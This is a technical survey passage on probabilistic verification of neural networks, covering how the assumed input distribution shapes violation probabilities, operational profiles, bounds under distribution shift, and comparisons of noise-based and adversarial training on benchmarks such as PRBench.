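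GA-AMLS estimates the probability under the fitted distribution and gives no bound on the true probability. The fitted distribution treats the coordinates of the rescaled activations as independent, and some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu trace several severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. The errors also vary widely from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, depending on the estimator. The reference values are uncertain too, because 4.3 billion draws contain only about four occurrences of an event with probability $10^{-9}$, which gives a relative error of 48%.

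These results all concern single tokens from models with at most four layers, but most harmful behaviour involves longer responses. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that estimates how often a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. It alters the model's activations to make harmful responses more common, then uses importance weights to recover their frequency in the original model. This needs far fewer samples than plain sampling, but only the sampled response varies, so the estimate does not measure how often other prompts lead to harm.

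## Which input distribution the number assumes

A violation probability depends on which inputs violate the property and on how often each input occurs. The network determines the first, but somebody has to assume the second, and changing that assumption can change the result enormously. The running example's violation probability is 0.5% under uniform inputs, 1.87% if each input has density $2x$, and 0.0017% if each has density $2(1-x)$.

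The highest of these figures is about 1,100 times the lowest. Changing the constant in the network from 1.9 to 1.999 shrinks the violating triangle and raises the ratio to about 12 million, because the density $2(1-x)$ falls to zero at the corner (1, 1). Rare violations often lie in low-probability regions, where engineers have the least data.

### Uniform and Gaussian inputs

The probabilities under a uniform distribution depend on which variable is uniform, so choosing one is not neutral. In ACAS Xu, let $x$ be the distance to the intruder as a fraction of its maximum. If $x$ is uniform, it has density 1, and the intruder is in the outer half of the range 50% of the time. If the intruder's position is uniform over a disc around the aircraft, $x$ has density $2x$, and the intruder is in the outer half 75% of the time.

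Restricting pixels to whole-number values also changes the violation probability. Suppose each pixel may move by up to one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Continuous uniform noise has a variance of 1/3 of a squared step, but if only −1, 0 and +1 are possible, each equally likely, the variance is 2/3. A weighted sum of many pixels then has a standard deviation 1.41 times as large. If the sum must drop by four standard deviations to change the answer under continuous noise, the restriction raises the violation probability from about 0.003% to 0.23%.

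In high dimension, a uniform distribution puts almost all its probability near the edge of the perturbation ball. With 784 pixels and the maximum norm, at least one pixel is within 1% of its limit in 99.96% of the ball. A network could therefore fail on every image within half the radius of the center without measurably changing the violation probability for the whole ball.

Gaussian noise requires a standard deviation, and a small error in it can greatly change the probability of a violation. If the noise must exceed six standard deviations to cause a violation, the probability is about one in a billion. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger, the probability is about one in 40 million, 25 times as high.

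Most studies also assume that the noise has the same distribution for every image and is independent across pixels. Real noise can depend on the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that noise may increase in dark areas and that motion blur depends on an object's speed. Zhao lists 15 papers that evaluate probabilistic robustness. Twelve use noise within a norm ball, two use changes such as rotation, and one alters characters in text. Zhao recommends that the distribution reflect how the system is used.

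### Distributions fitted to data

The violation probability depends on how the inputs vary together, as well as on the distribution of each one. Suppose both inputs of the running example are uniform between 0 and 1. If they are independent, the violation probability is 0.5%. If they are always equal, it is 5%, because a violation occurs whenever both exceed 0.95. If one is always 1 minus the other, their sum is always 1, so no violation occurs. With other kinds of dependence, the probability can come arbitrarily close to 10%.

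A Bayesian network (unrelated to the Bayesian neural networks described earlier) can represent such dependence. It consists of a graph of which variables depend directly on which, and a distribution for each variable given those it depends on. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) used FairSquare to check 13 small programs that predict income, including decision trees and neural networks, for fairness between women and men. It fitted three input distributions to the same data: one with independent variables, a Bayesian network, and that network with an added constraint.

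Under independent variables, FairSquare reached a verdict on 11 programs and found all of them fair. Under the first Bayesian network, six of these 11 were unfair. The result under independent variables is not very informative, because a program that does not use a person's sex must give women and men each outcome at the same rate if sex is independent of everything the program does use. The two smallest neural networks were fair under all three distributions.

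*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) suggests that a government agency could publish an input distribution, for instance from census data, and require organizations to check their programs against it. This would stop a company from choosing whichever distribution makes its program look fair. But a job's applicants may differ from the general population, so a hiring program could pass the check and still treat them unfairly.

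Images have too many variables for a hand-built graph, but a generative model can learn their distribution. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues use a generator network $g$ to turn a short list of standard normal numbers $z$ into an image, which they feed to the network $f$. They split the space of $z$ into boxes, whose probabilities are easy to compute, and analyse $f(g(z))$ on each box. Then they add up the probabilities of the boxes where they can prove that the output changes slowly enough.

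The resulting bound holds with certainty for the generator's images, but not for real ones. A generator that takes eight numbers can produce only images on an eight-dimensional surface within the 784-dimensional space of digit images. Adding faint random noise to a generated image almost always moves it off that surface, to an image that the generator has zero probability of producing.

For language models, people usually write the distribution by hand. Lumos programs, for example, set how often each question or weather condition appears, and a certified rate applies to that mixture.

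### Operational profiles

Software engineers use the term operational profile for the probability distribution of the inputs that a system receives in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, use it to estimate how often a classifier will be wrong. They divide the input space into small cells and compute

$$\lambda=\sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i,$$

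where $\lambda_i$ is the share of wrong answers in cell $i$ and $Op_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in that cell. They estimate $Op_i$ with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every recorded input and adds the bumps up. This doesn't require labels, so logs from earlier systems or simulations can supply the data.

| Data | Test error | Cells weighted equally | Cells weighted by profile |
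|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the unit square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The profile raises the error rate for the points in the square because the network's mistakes lie near the middle, where most of the data are. It lowers the rate on MNIST by almost two thirds, which suggests that the network fails mostly around unusual digits. It hardly changes the rate on CIFAR-10.

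The image results are rough because Zhao and colleagues compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, evaluate only the most probable cells, and give no confidence bounds. For the points in the square, they give a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%. They calculate it by adding 1.96 times the reported variance, but their formula requires the standard deviation. Unless the table mislabels standard deviations as variances, the bound should be about 0.88%. They also treat errors in different cells as independent, which they acknowledge is hard to justify. Each bump is about 50 cells wide, so neighbouring weights tend to be wrong in the same direction.

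The method also assumes that the recorded data come from the profile. Training sets often don't, because developers collect similar numbers of examples for each class. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of inputs from a common class and 20% from a rare one. Its error rate on a balanced set is 10.5%, but if the rare class makes up 1% of real inputs, its error rate in use is 1.19%.

Zhao and colleagues assume a uniform distribution within each cell, although natural variation, such as in lighting, may not be uniform. For cells without data, they treat the network's majority answer as correct. If the network is mostly wrong in such a cell, they would therefore count it as mostly right. This is most likely to happen where inputs are rare.

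### How tools restrict the choice

An engineer who has a realistic distribution may still be unable to use it, because each method requires different information.

| Method | What it needs from the input distribution |
|---|---|
| PV and other methods that split the input space into boxes | The exact probability of any box |
| PROVEN | Gaussian noise, or independent, symmetric and bounded noise |
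| Multilevel splitting | Random draws, and the relative density of any two inputs |
| Plain sampling | Random draws |

Boetius and colleagues list the distributions that PV can handle, including independent variables with known cumulative distribution functions, mixtures of such distributions, and Bayesian networks built from them. The probability of a box under a correlated Gaussian has no closed formula, but any such Gaussian can be written as $As+\mu$, where $s$ is a vector of independent standard normal variables. PV treats this formula as an extra first layer of the network and splits the space of $s$ rather than the original input space.

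The input distribution can also be conditioned. To restrict the inputs to a polytope, PV bounds the probability that an input is in the polytope and safe, bounds the probability that it is in the polytope, and divides the first by the second. A sampling tool can discard the draws that don't meet the condition, as VeriFair, the tool in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), does for FairSquare's benchmarks. If one draw in 100 meets the condition, the tool needs 100 draws on average for each one it keeps.

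Sampling therefore suits recorded data better than PV does. A tester can draw inputs directly from a flight log, while PV needs a formula fitted to the log. PV's bounds hold with certainty for the formula, but they don't account for the error in fitting it.

### Carrying a bound over to another distribution

Suppose an engineer has proved a bound under a distribution $p$, but the real inputs follow $q$. If PV's boxes are still available, the simplest solution is to recompute their probabilities under $q$. If only the bound is available, or nobody knows $q$ exactly, the engineer needs a general relation between $p$ and $q$.

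One option is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any set of inputs. If $V$ is the set of violating inputs, then by definition

$$P_q[V]\le P_p[V]+d_{TV}(p,q).$$

In the running example, the distance between the uniform distribution and the one with density $2x$ for each input is 0.361. The bound under the second distribution is therefore 36.6%, although the true violation probability is 1.87%. The bound can still be loose when the two distributions are close, if violations are rare. For example, if the violation probability under $p$ is one in a million and the distance is 0.001, the bound is about one in a thousand.

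A cap on the density ratio works better for rare violations. If $q(x)\le M\,p(x)$ for every input, integrating both sides over $V$ gives

$$P_q[V]\le M\,P_p[V].$$

If each input has density $2x$, the joint density $4x_1x_2$ is at most 4 times the uniform density, so the violation probability is at most 4 × 0.5% = 2%. This is close to the true 1.87% because the violating triangle lies where the ratio of the two densities is near its maximum. For the density $2(1-x)$, the ratio is also at most 4, but the resulting 2% bound is 1,200 times the true value. The same reasoning applies to statistical bounds. If 598 draws from $p$ contain no violations, the violation probability is at most 0.5% under $p$ with 95% confidence, and therefore at most 2% under $q$ with the same confidence.

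The cap $M$ grows quickly with the number of inputs. If the ratio can reach 1.1 for each of five independent inputs, $M$ is about 1.6, but for 784 pixels it is about $3\times10^{32}$, which makes the bound useless. $M$ is infinite if $p$ and $q$ are Gaussians with the same mean and $q$ is even slightly wider, because the ratio then grows without limit in the tails. If $p$ is wider, the ratio is bounded, so it is safer to prove the original bound under a distribution that is too wide than one that is too narrow.

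Data alone cannot establish $M$, because a small region with a very high ratio may contain none of the recorded inputs. Someone has to justify $M$ from knowledge of the system, for example by arguing that no type of encounter could become more than four times as common.

### Working with a set of distributions

If several distributions are plausible, an engineer can ask for a bound that holds for all of them. The bound is more useful when more is known about the inputs. In the running example, independent uniform inputs each have mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, with no correlation. Among all distributions that match these facts, the violation probability can be as high as about 17%. Knowing that each input is uniform lowers the limit to 10%, and knowing that they are also independent makes the probability exactly 0.5%.

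Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, fixes only the mean and covariance of the input distribution. The method extends the semidefinite approach of Fazlyab and colleagues. It bounds the conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, for the worst distribution with that mean and covariance. The bound therefore reflects how severe failures are as well as how often they happen.

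*Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) covers inputs whose individual distributions are only partly known. A copula describes how variables depend on each other, separately from their individual distributions, and an imprecise copula allows for a range of possible dependences. The method computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of each cell of the input space and uses them to get guaranteed bounds for the network's output.

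### Non-parametric probabilistic robustness

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, apply the same idea to perturbations of an image. Let $B$ be the set of permitted perturbations, and let $c(e)$ be 1 if the classifier gives the correct label after perturbation $e$ and 0 otherwise. For a single image, the three kinds of robustness are

$$AR=\inf_{e\in B}c(e),\qquad PR=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\omega}[c(e)],\qquad NPPR=\inf_{\omega'\in\mathcal P}\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\omega'}[c(e)].$$

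Adversarial robustness ($AR$) takes the worst perturbation, and probabilistic robustness ($PR$) averages over one distribution ω. Non-parametric probabilistic robustness ($NPPR$) takes the worst average over a set $\mathcal P$ of permitted distributions on $B$. If ω belongs to $\mathcal P$, then

$$AR\le NPPR\le PR.$$

The right-hand inequality holds because the lowest value over a set cannot exceed the value for any of its members. The left-hand inequality holds because an average of $c(e)$ is never below the smallest value of $c(e)$ for any distribution in $\mathcal P$, including the worst one. Averaging over all images preserves both inequalities.

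If $\mathcal P$ contains every distribution, $NPPR$ equals $AR$. When $AR=1$, all three values are 1. When $AR=0$, some perturbation $e^*$ makes the classifier fail, and the average under the distribution that always produces $e^*$ is 0.

Wang and colleagues note that the inequality can be strict if $\mathcal P$ contains only continuous distributions and the harmful perturbations have zero volume. This exception hardly matters for ordinary classifiers. If a perturbation gives a wrong label the strictly highest score, nearby perturbations do too, and a continuous distribution can put all its probability on them, so $NPPR$ still equals $AR$.

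To get a value in between, the set must limit how concentrated a distribution can be, as the cap on the density ratio does. If $\mathcal P$ contains all densities up to $M$ times a reference density, and the violation probability under the reference is ε, the worst distribution puts the maximum density on every violation, and $NPPR$ is exactly $1-M\varepsilon$ (or 0 if that is negative). In the running example, $M=4$ gives 98%.

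### What the experiments measure

Wang and colleagues use a small neural network to search for a harmful distribution. For each image, the network outputs the parameters of a mixture of $K$ Gaussians. The method draws a coarse noise pattern from this mixture, enlarges it to the size of the image, and limits the change to each pixel. Wang and colleagues train the small network for 50 passes over the training data to make the classifier fail, then measure how often the classifier stays correct on test images with noise drawn from the learned distribution.

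The table shows the percentage of ResNet18's originally correct answers that stay correct when each pixel may change by up to 16/255. ResNet18 is a common image classifier, and AutoAttack is a standard collection of adversarial attacks.

| Dataset | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 95.3% | 76.3% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 58.7% | 0.02% |
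| Tiny ImageNet | 95.2% | 92.3% | 53.2% | 0.00% |

Across 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, the learned noise left between 52% and 87% of answers correct, compared with 83% to 97% for uniform noise. The gap narrows at smaller radii. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 4/255, 96.8% of answers were correct under learned noise and 99.7% under uniform noise.

These results show that a classifier can do well under uniform noise and much worse under other noise of the same maximum size. The estimate is not a lower limit on robustness, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a conservative answer to how robust a model is "at least". The search finds one harmful distribution, and a worse one may exist. If the noise may depend on the image and follow any distribution, the ordering implies that the true minimum is at or below the AutoAttack result, which is practically zero.

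Other results also show that the search stops well short of the minimum. With seven Gaussians on CIFAR-10, noise that had to be the same for all images left 73.3% of answers correct, while noise that could adapt to each image left 84.2%. Adaptive noise can ignore the image, so its true minimum is no higher than 73.3%, and the search must have missed it by at least 10.9 percentage points. For noise that depends only on the correct label, leaving out the enlargement step lowered the result from 64.9% to 36.9%. Wang and colleagues excluded this version from the main experiments because it takes a lot of computation and trains unstably. In a small test with a single Gaussian, the result fell from 50% after 100 passes to 34% after 500.

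They bound the error from using only $K$ Gaussians by the largest total variation distance between a permitted distribution and the nearest mixture. If the permitted set includes a distribution that always produces the same perturbation, that distance is 1, because any Gaussian mixture with a density gives a single point zero probability. The bound then allows an error of up to 100 percentage points. It also doesn't cover error from the search failing to find the best mixture.

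Natural changes can also reduce accuracy below the estimate. The mildest motion blur left fewer answers correct than the learned noise did on 7 of the 12 classifiers. Blur can change a pixel by more than 16/255, so it falls outside the permitted set.

### Shift after deployment

Inputs can change after a network goes into use, and even a small change can greatly increase a small violation probability. Suppose a network fails on one input in 100,000. If 0.1% of its inputs then come from a new sensor, and it fails on all of those, the failure rate rises about a hundredfold, to 0.101%. Monitoring might not reveal this quickly, since it takes about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one from the new sensor.

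Zhao and colleagues suggest re-estimating the operational profile from incoming data and adding a detector for sudden changes. If the network's errors in each cell are already known, only the weights $Op_i$ need updating. This works for changes in how often familiar inputs occur, but new kinds of input may fall in untested cells.

A system can also change its own input distribution. ACAS Xu chooses which network to run based on the previous advisory, so the "weak left" network runs only after one of the networks has recommended a weak left turn. Retraining one of the 45 networks can therefore change the inputs the others receive, and violation probabilities computed for them from old flight data may no longer apply.

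### Violations with probability zero

A distribution can also exclude violations. If both inputs of the running example are uniform between 0 and 0.9, their sum never exceeds 1.8, so the violation probability is zero. A verifier that checks the whole unit square still returns SAT. A bound on the density ratio cannot extend the zero probability to a distribution that includes the corner, because the ratio is infinite there.

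Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, argue that it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it fails only on very unlikely inputs. They acknowledge that the input distribution is usually unknown and has to be approximated from data. If the approximation assigns zero probability to some kind of input, that may only mean that the data contained no examples of it, and an attacker would have no reason to avoid such inputs.

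Sometimes the system can enforce the assumption. In the example, if the system rejects every reading above 0.9 before the network runs, no violating input reaches the network, whatever the distribution.

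## How far random failure rates and worst-case results diverge in practice

The same network can score almost perfectly against random perturbations and zero against worst-case ones. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) explains that this is possible because adversarial robustness depends only on whether the probability of a consistent answer is below one, not on how far below.

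### What PRBench compares

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured both kinds of robustness on 229 image classifiers. The classifiers cover seven datasets, from MNIST digits to a 50-class subset of ImageNet, and ten architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers. The benchmark includes 13 training methods, most of them from three families.

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss (a measure of error) on unmodified images. Adversarial training searches the perturbation ball around each image for a perturbation with high loss, then trains on the perturbed image. The usual search, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes small steps that raise the loss and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. The variants TRADES, MART and logit pairing also penalize differences between the outputs for the clean and perturbed images. KL-PGD, which *PRBench* introduces,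 searches for the perturbation that changes the output most.

Noise training replaces the search with random draws from a uniform, Gaussian or Laplace distribution. This family also includes probabilistically robust learning, which focuses on the worst of several draws. AT-PR, a 2025 hybrid outside the three families, runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of failures around it.

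Zhang and colleagues measure probabilistic robustness by drawing 100 random perturbations per test image and recording how often the network still classifies the image correctly. They average this rate over the images that the network classifies correctly without perturbation. A second score is the share of these images that stay correct under at least 99% of the perturbations. With 100 draws this score is rough, since an image with a true failure rate of 2% still passes 40% of the time.

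Adversarial robustness here is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly under attack. Attacks can miss harmful perturbations, so this share is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

### Both scores on the same networks

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training and AutoAttack both limit perturbations to 8/255 per pixel. The last two columns use uniform noise, up to 8/255 in the first and up to about four times that in the second.

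| Training | Correct without noise | Correct under AutoAttack | Answers kept, noise 8/255 | Answers kept, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.1% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.5% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.3% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.68% | 95.5% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.63% | 94.9% |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 49.0% | 99.55% | 94.6% |
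| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 99.63% | 94.7% |

The network with ordinary training keeps 97.64% of its correct answers under small random noise and none under attack. Under noise, it fails at most 1% of the time on about 90% of the images, so the other 10% must account for at least three fifths of the failures.

Some rankings change with the measure. AT-PR has the best score under small noise but the worst AutoAttack score of the adversarially trained networks. However, the noise scores of these networks differ by less than half a percentage point, so their order may not be meaningful. Probabilistically robust learning has higher accuracy than uniform noise training against a 20-step PGD attack, 33.5% to 0.05%, but lower accuracy under random noise. The 33.5% is not evidence of worst-case robustness, because the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the same network's accuracy to zero.

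Adversarial training can also protect against kinds of noise not used in training. Under Gaussian noise with a limit of 0.12, the PGD-trained network kept 91.5% of its correct answers, while a network trained on Gaussian noise kept 70.5%. These results contrast with NPAQ's counts, which suggested, with wide error margins, that adversarial training can increase the number of misleading inputs.

### Is probabilistic robustness free?

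Zhang and colleagues conclude that probabilistic robustness comes "for free" with adversarial training, and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. But their noise scores exclude every image that the network misclassifies without noise, and adversarial training increases the number of such images. It lowered this ResNet-18's ordinary accuracy by between 7 and 21 percentage points.

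Multiplying the noise score by the accuracy without noise changes the ranking. The product is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the noise is added.

| Training | Noise 8/255 | Noise 0.08 | Noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 82.4% |
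| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |

Under small noise, the PGD network misclassifies more than twice as many images as the network with ordinary training. The adversarially trained networks are clearly better than the ordinarily trained one only under stronger noise. The network trained with Gaussian noise matches or beats the PGD network at all three noise levels.

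For a large vision transformer with pretrained weights, ordinary training scores higher than PGD training even at 0.12, with 86.7% compared with 85.6%. Under AutoAttack, however, ordinary training scores 0% and PGD training scores 43%.

Leaving out misclassified images makes sense for measuring how often noise breaks a correct answer, but not for measuring how often the network will be wrong. Zhang and colleagues defend leaving them out by citing an earlier paper that says a misclassified input should have a robustness of zero. But an input that scores zero still counts toward the average, so this supports including all images.

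Their own overfitting figures also seem to count all images. For PGD, they report a gap of 11.4 percentage points between the noise scores on training and test images, but with a test score of 99.63%, the training score could be at most 0.37 points higher.

### Objectives between the average and the worst case

Noise training minimizes the mean loss over perturbations, and adversarial training minimizes the maximum. Several objectives lie between the two. Suppose an image has 100 equally likely perturbations, of which 90 give a loss of 0.1, nine give a loss of 1, and one gives a loss of 10. The mean loss is 0.28 and the maximum is 10.

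Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, ignore a fraction ρ of the perturbations. If $L$ is the loss under a random perturbation, their objective for one image is

$$u_\rho=\inf\{u : P[L>u]\le\rho\}.$$

With ρ = 5%, this is 1 in the example, because only one perturbation in 100 gives a higher value. If the loss only records whether the answer is wrong, the objective counts the images on which the violation probability exceeds ρ.

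The quantity $u_\rho$ is hard to optimize. The training algorithm therefore minimizes conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst fraction ρ, which is never smaller than $u_\rho$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_{\alpha}\left\{\alpha+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,L-\alpha)]}{\rho}\right\}.$$

In the example, the worst five losses are 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so their mean is 2.8. The formula gives the same value at α = 1, since 1 + (0.01 × 9)/0.05 = 2.8. The algorithm draws random perturbations, adjusts α until about a fraction ρ of the losses exceed it, and then changes the network's weights to reduce those losses.

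This substitute gives a lot of weight to perturbations that the original objective ignores. The single loss of 10 has no effect on $u_\rho$ but contributes 2 of the 2.8. The number of draws also limits the algorithm. With 20 draws per image, as in *PRBench*, a ρ below 5% amounts to less than one draw, so the algorithm can only work on the worst of the 20.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, instead raise the loss to a power $q$, take the mean, and undo the power:

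$$\|L\|_q=\big(\mathbb{E}[L^q]\big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q=1$ this is the mean. As $q$ grows, the largest losses dominate, and the value approaches the maximum.

| Objective | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Mean ($q=1$) | 0.28 |
| Loss after ignoring the worst 5% | 1 |
| $q=2$ | 1.05 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 2.8 |
| $q=10$ | 6.3 |
| $q=100$ | 9.5 |
| Maximum | 10 |

Robey and colleagues object that $q$ has no clear relationship to robustness, whereas ρ is simply the share of perturbations that may fail.

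For large $q$, plain sampling underestimates the value because it rarely finds the highest losses. Rice and colleagues use the identity

$$\ln\|L\|_q=\frac1q\int_0^q\mathbb{E}_t[\ln L]\,dt,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over perturbations weighted in proportion to $L^t$. Their algorithm raises $t$ gradually from 0 to $q$ while a gradient-guided Markov chain moves the perturbation towards higher losses. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the way.

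The table shows their results on CIFAR-10; a lower loss is better. The last column is the highest loss a PGD attack found, averaged over images.

| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

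Adversarial training is the worst of the three at $q=1$, but it does better than ordinary training by $q=10$ and noise training by $q=100$. Plain sampling would have hidden much of this, because it estimated the loss for ordinary training at $q=1000$ as only 1.216.

Even the better estimate, 4.991, is far below the 18.142 that the attack found. The sampler may have missed the worst regions, or the true value could be this low. In 3,072 dimensions, a region half as wide as the ball in every direction fills only about $10^{-925}$ of its volume, which is too little to dominate the average even at $q=1000$.

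### The accuracy cost of probabilistically robust learning

Robey and colleagues wanted to avoid the loss of ordinary accuracy that adversarial training causes. They prove this is possible in a simple setting with two Gaussian classes, a linear classifier and perturbations drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball. For any fixed ρ above zero, the loss of accuracy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ as the input dimension $d$ grows, but it does not vanish at ρ = 0.

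The drawback disappears because the requirement is much weaker. A random perturbation in high dimension is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, including the one that matters for classification. With 784 inputs and ρ = 1%, the classifier only has to tolerate a shift of about 8% of the radius in that direction. With ρ at one in a billion, the shift is only about 21%. The changes to individual inputs mostly cancel along that direction, as in the earlier example with 784 noisy pixels.

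In the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10, the method reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly and gave no protection against attacks. The third column shows the published share of all test images that the network classifies correctly under at least 99% of uniform noise. The fourth column shows this share relative to the images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

| Training | Correct without noise | Correct under PGD attack | 99% robust, all images | 99% robust, correct images only |
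|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% | 83.9% |
| PGD | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% | 97.6% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% | 94.4% |

This largely explains why the two papers disagree about which method is best. Probabilistically robust learning wins if all images count, and PGD wins if only correctly classified images do. (The paper reports a lead of more than six percentage points over every other method. Its table gives 5.65 over DALE, another form of adversarial training.)

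The results on other datasets were similar. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, probabilistically robust learning reached 95.0% accuracy without noise, slightly above ordinary training. On MNIST, it reached 99.3% without noise but only 26% under attack, compared with 94% under attack for PGD.

*PRBench* could not fully reproduce the method's small accuracy loss and low computing requirements. Its version lost about five percentage points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the original lost about half a point. It also took 61 seconds per pass over the training data, twice as long as PGD, although Robey and colleagues had said the method needed considerably less computation than adversarial training.

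### Training methods of 2025 and 2026

In *PRBench*, AT-PR kept more of its accuracy without noise than most adversarial training methods and had the best score under small noise. But it took 160 seconds per pass, while KL-PGD was more accurate without noise and took about a sixth of the time.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. They describe it as pushing apart two distributions, one concentrated near the original image and the other concentrated where the loss is high. Written out, the terms for the two distributions combine into the mean loss under random noise, and the bound becomes

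$$PR\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{L_{\min}},$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that a misclassified input can have. This is Markov's inequality. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $L_{\min}$ is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$, because a misclassified input gives the correct class a probability of at most ½. The mean loss of 0.28 in the example above guarantees only that at least 60% of perturbations are harmless, while the true share is at least 90%.

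Improving this bound means lowering the mean loss under noise, as noise training does. The practical algorithm is closer to adversarial training. It uses noisy gradient steps to generate one adversarial example per image and weights each example by $e^{-\beta L}$, where $L$ is its loss, so that extreme examples count less. But with the suggested β = 0.001, an example with a loss of 10 counts only 1% less than one with a loss of zero.

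The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise scores exceed the accuracy without noise, so they must refer only to correctly classified images, as in *PRBench*.

| Training | Correct without noise | Correct under PGD attack | Answers kept, noise scale 0.1 | Answers kept, noise scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 16.4% |
| PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
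| Clean logit pairing | 83.2% | 44.1% | 95.4% | 78.8% |
| AT-PR | 80.3% | 40.6% | 95.3% | 78.2% |
| Probabilistic Adversarial Training | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |

The new method scored 0.3 to 3.6 percentage points higher than PGD under noise and 13 points lower under attack. It had the best noise scores in all four combinations of dataset and architecture. Its largest gain over PGD at scale 0.2 was on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-18, where it scored 59.8% and PGD scored 46.9%.

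If all images count, the new method still does best at scale 0.2. At scale 0.1, clean logit pairing gets more images right in all four combinations. The comparison leaves out noise training, although the theory points to it and it did well in *PRBench*.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir attribute part of the improvement to the weights. Removing them lowered the CIFAR-100 score at scale 0.2 from 67.1% to 64.0% on the larger network but made no difference on the ResNet-18 (59.8% either way). Weights that differ by about 1% seem unlikely to cause a three-point change, so variation between training runs may explain it.

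### The largest perturbation each input survives

Worst-case results also lose information when a single number summarizes many inputs. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) compute a critical radius for each input, the largest radius at which a verifier can prove that the whole perturbation ball keeps the correct label. They run verification queries at several radii in parallel. A proof at radius 0.02 makes a query at 0.01 unnecessary, and a counterexample at 0.02 makes a query at 0.03 unnecessary.

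The critical radii of many inputs form a robustness distribution. Robust accuracy is one point on this distribution, the share of inputs whose critical radius is at least a chosen value. Two networks can have the same robust accuracy at that value even though one fails just beyond it and the other tolerates far larger perturbations.

Bosman and colleagues analysed 12 MNIST networks from the verification literature. For 11 of them, a statistical test found the critical radii consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. They found no significant difference between training and test images. Images that were hard to break in one network also tended to be hard to break in others, though with exceptions. Adversarial training improved the distributions in most cases, but most of the resulting distributions were not log-normal. On CIFAR-10 and a set of German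 traffic signs, complete verification was too slow to give precise distributions for some networks.

Two networks with the same average critical radius can differ widely in how fragile their most fragile inputs are. Suppose the critical radii are log-normally distributed with mean 0.02 in both networks, but the standard deviation of their logarithm is 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second. The most fragile 5% of inputs have critical radii below 0.0078 in the first network and below 0.0023 in the second.

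Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, therefore propose reporting a quantile. The user chooses a tolerated share σ of inputs, such as 5%, and the robustness margin is the radius $r_\sigma$ for which

$$P[r^*<r_\sigma]=\sigma,$$

where $r^*$ is the critical radius of a random, correctly classified input. In their experiments, reliably identifying the more robust of two networks took about 200 inputs without assumptions about the distribution, and about 100 under the log-normal assumption.

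The fragile inputs may also come mostly from particular classes. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that robustness distributions on MNIST differ significantly between digits in most cases, which an average over all ten digits would not show.

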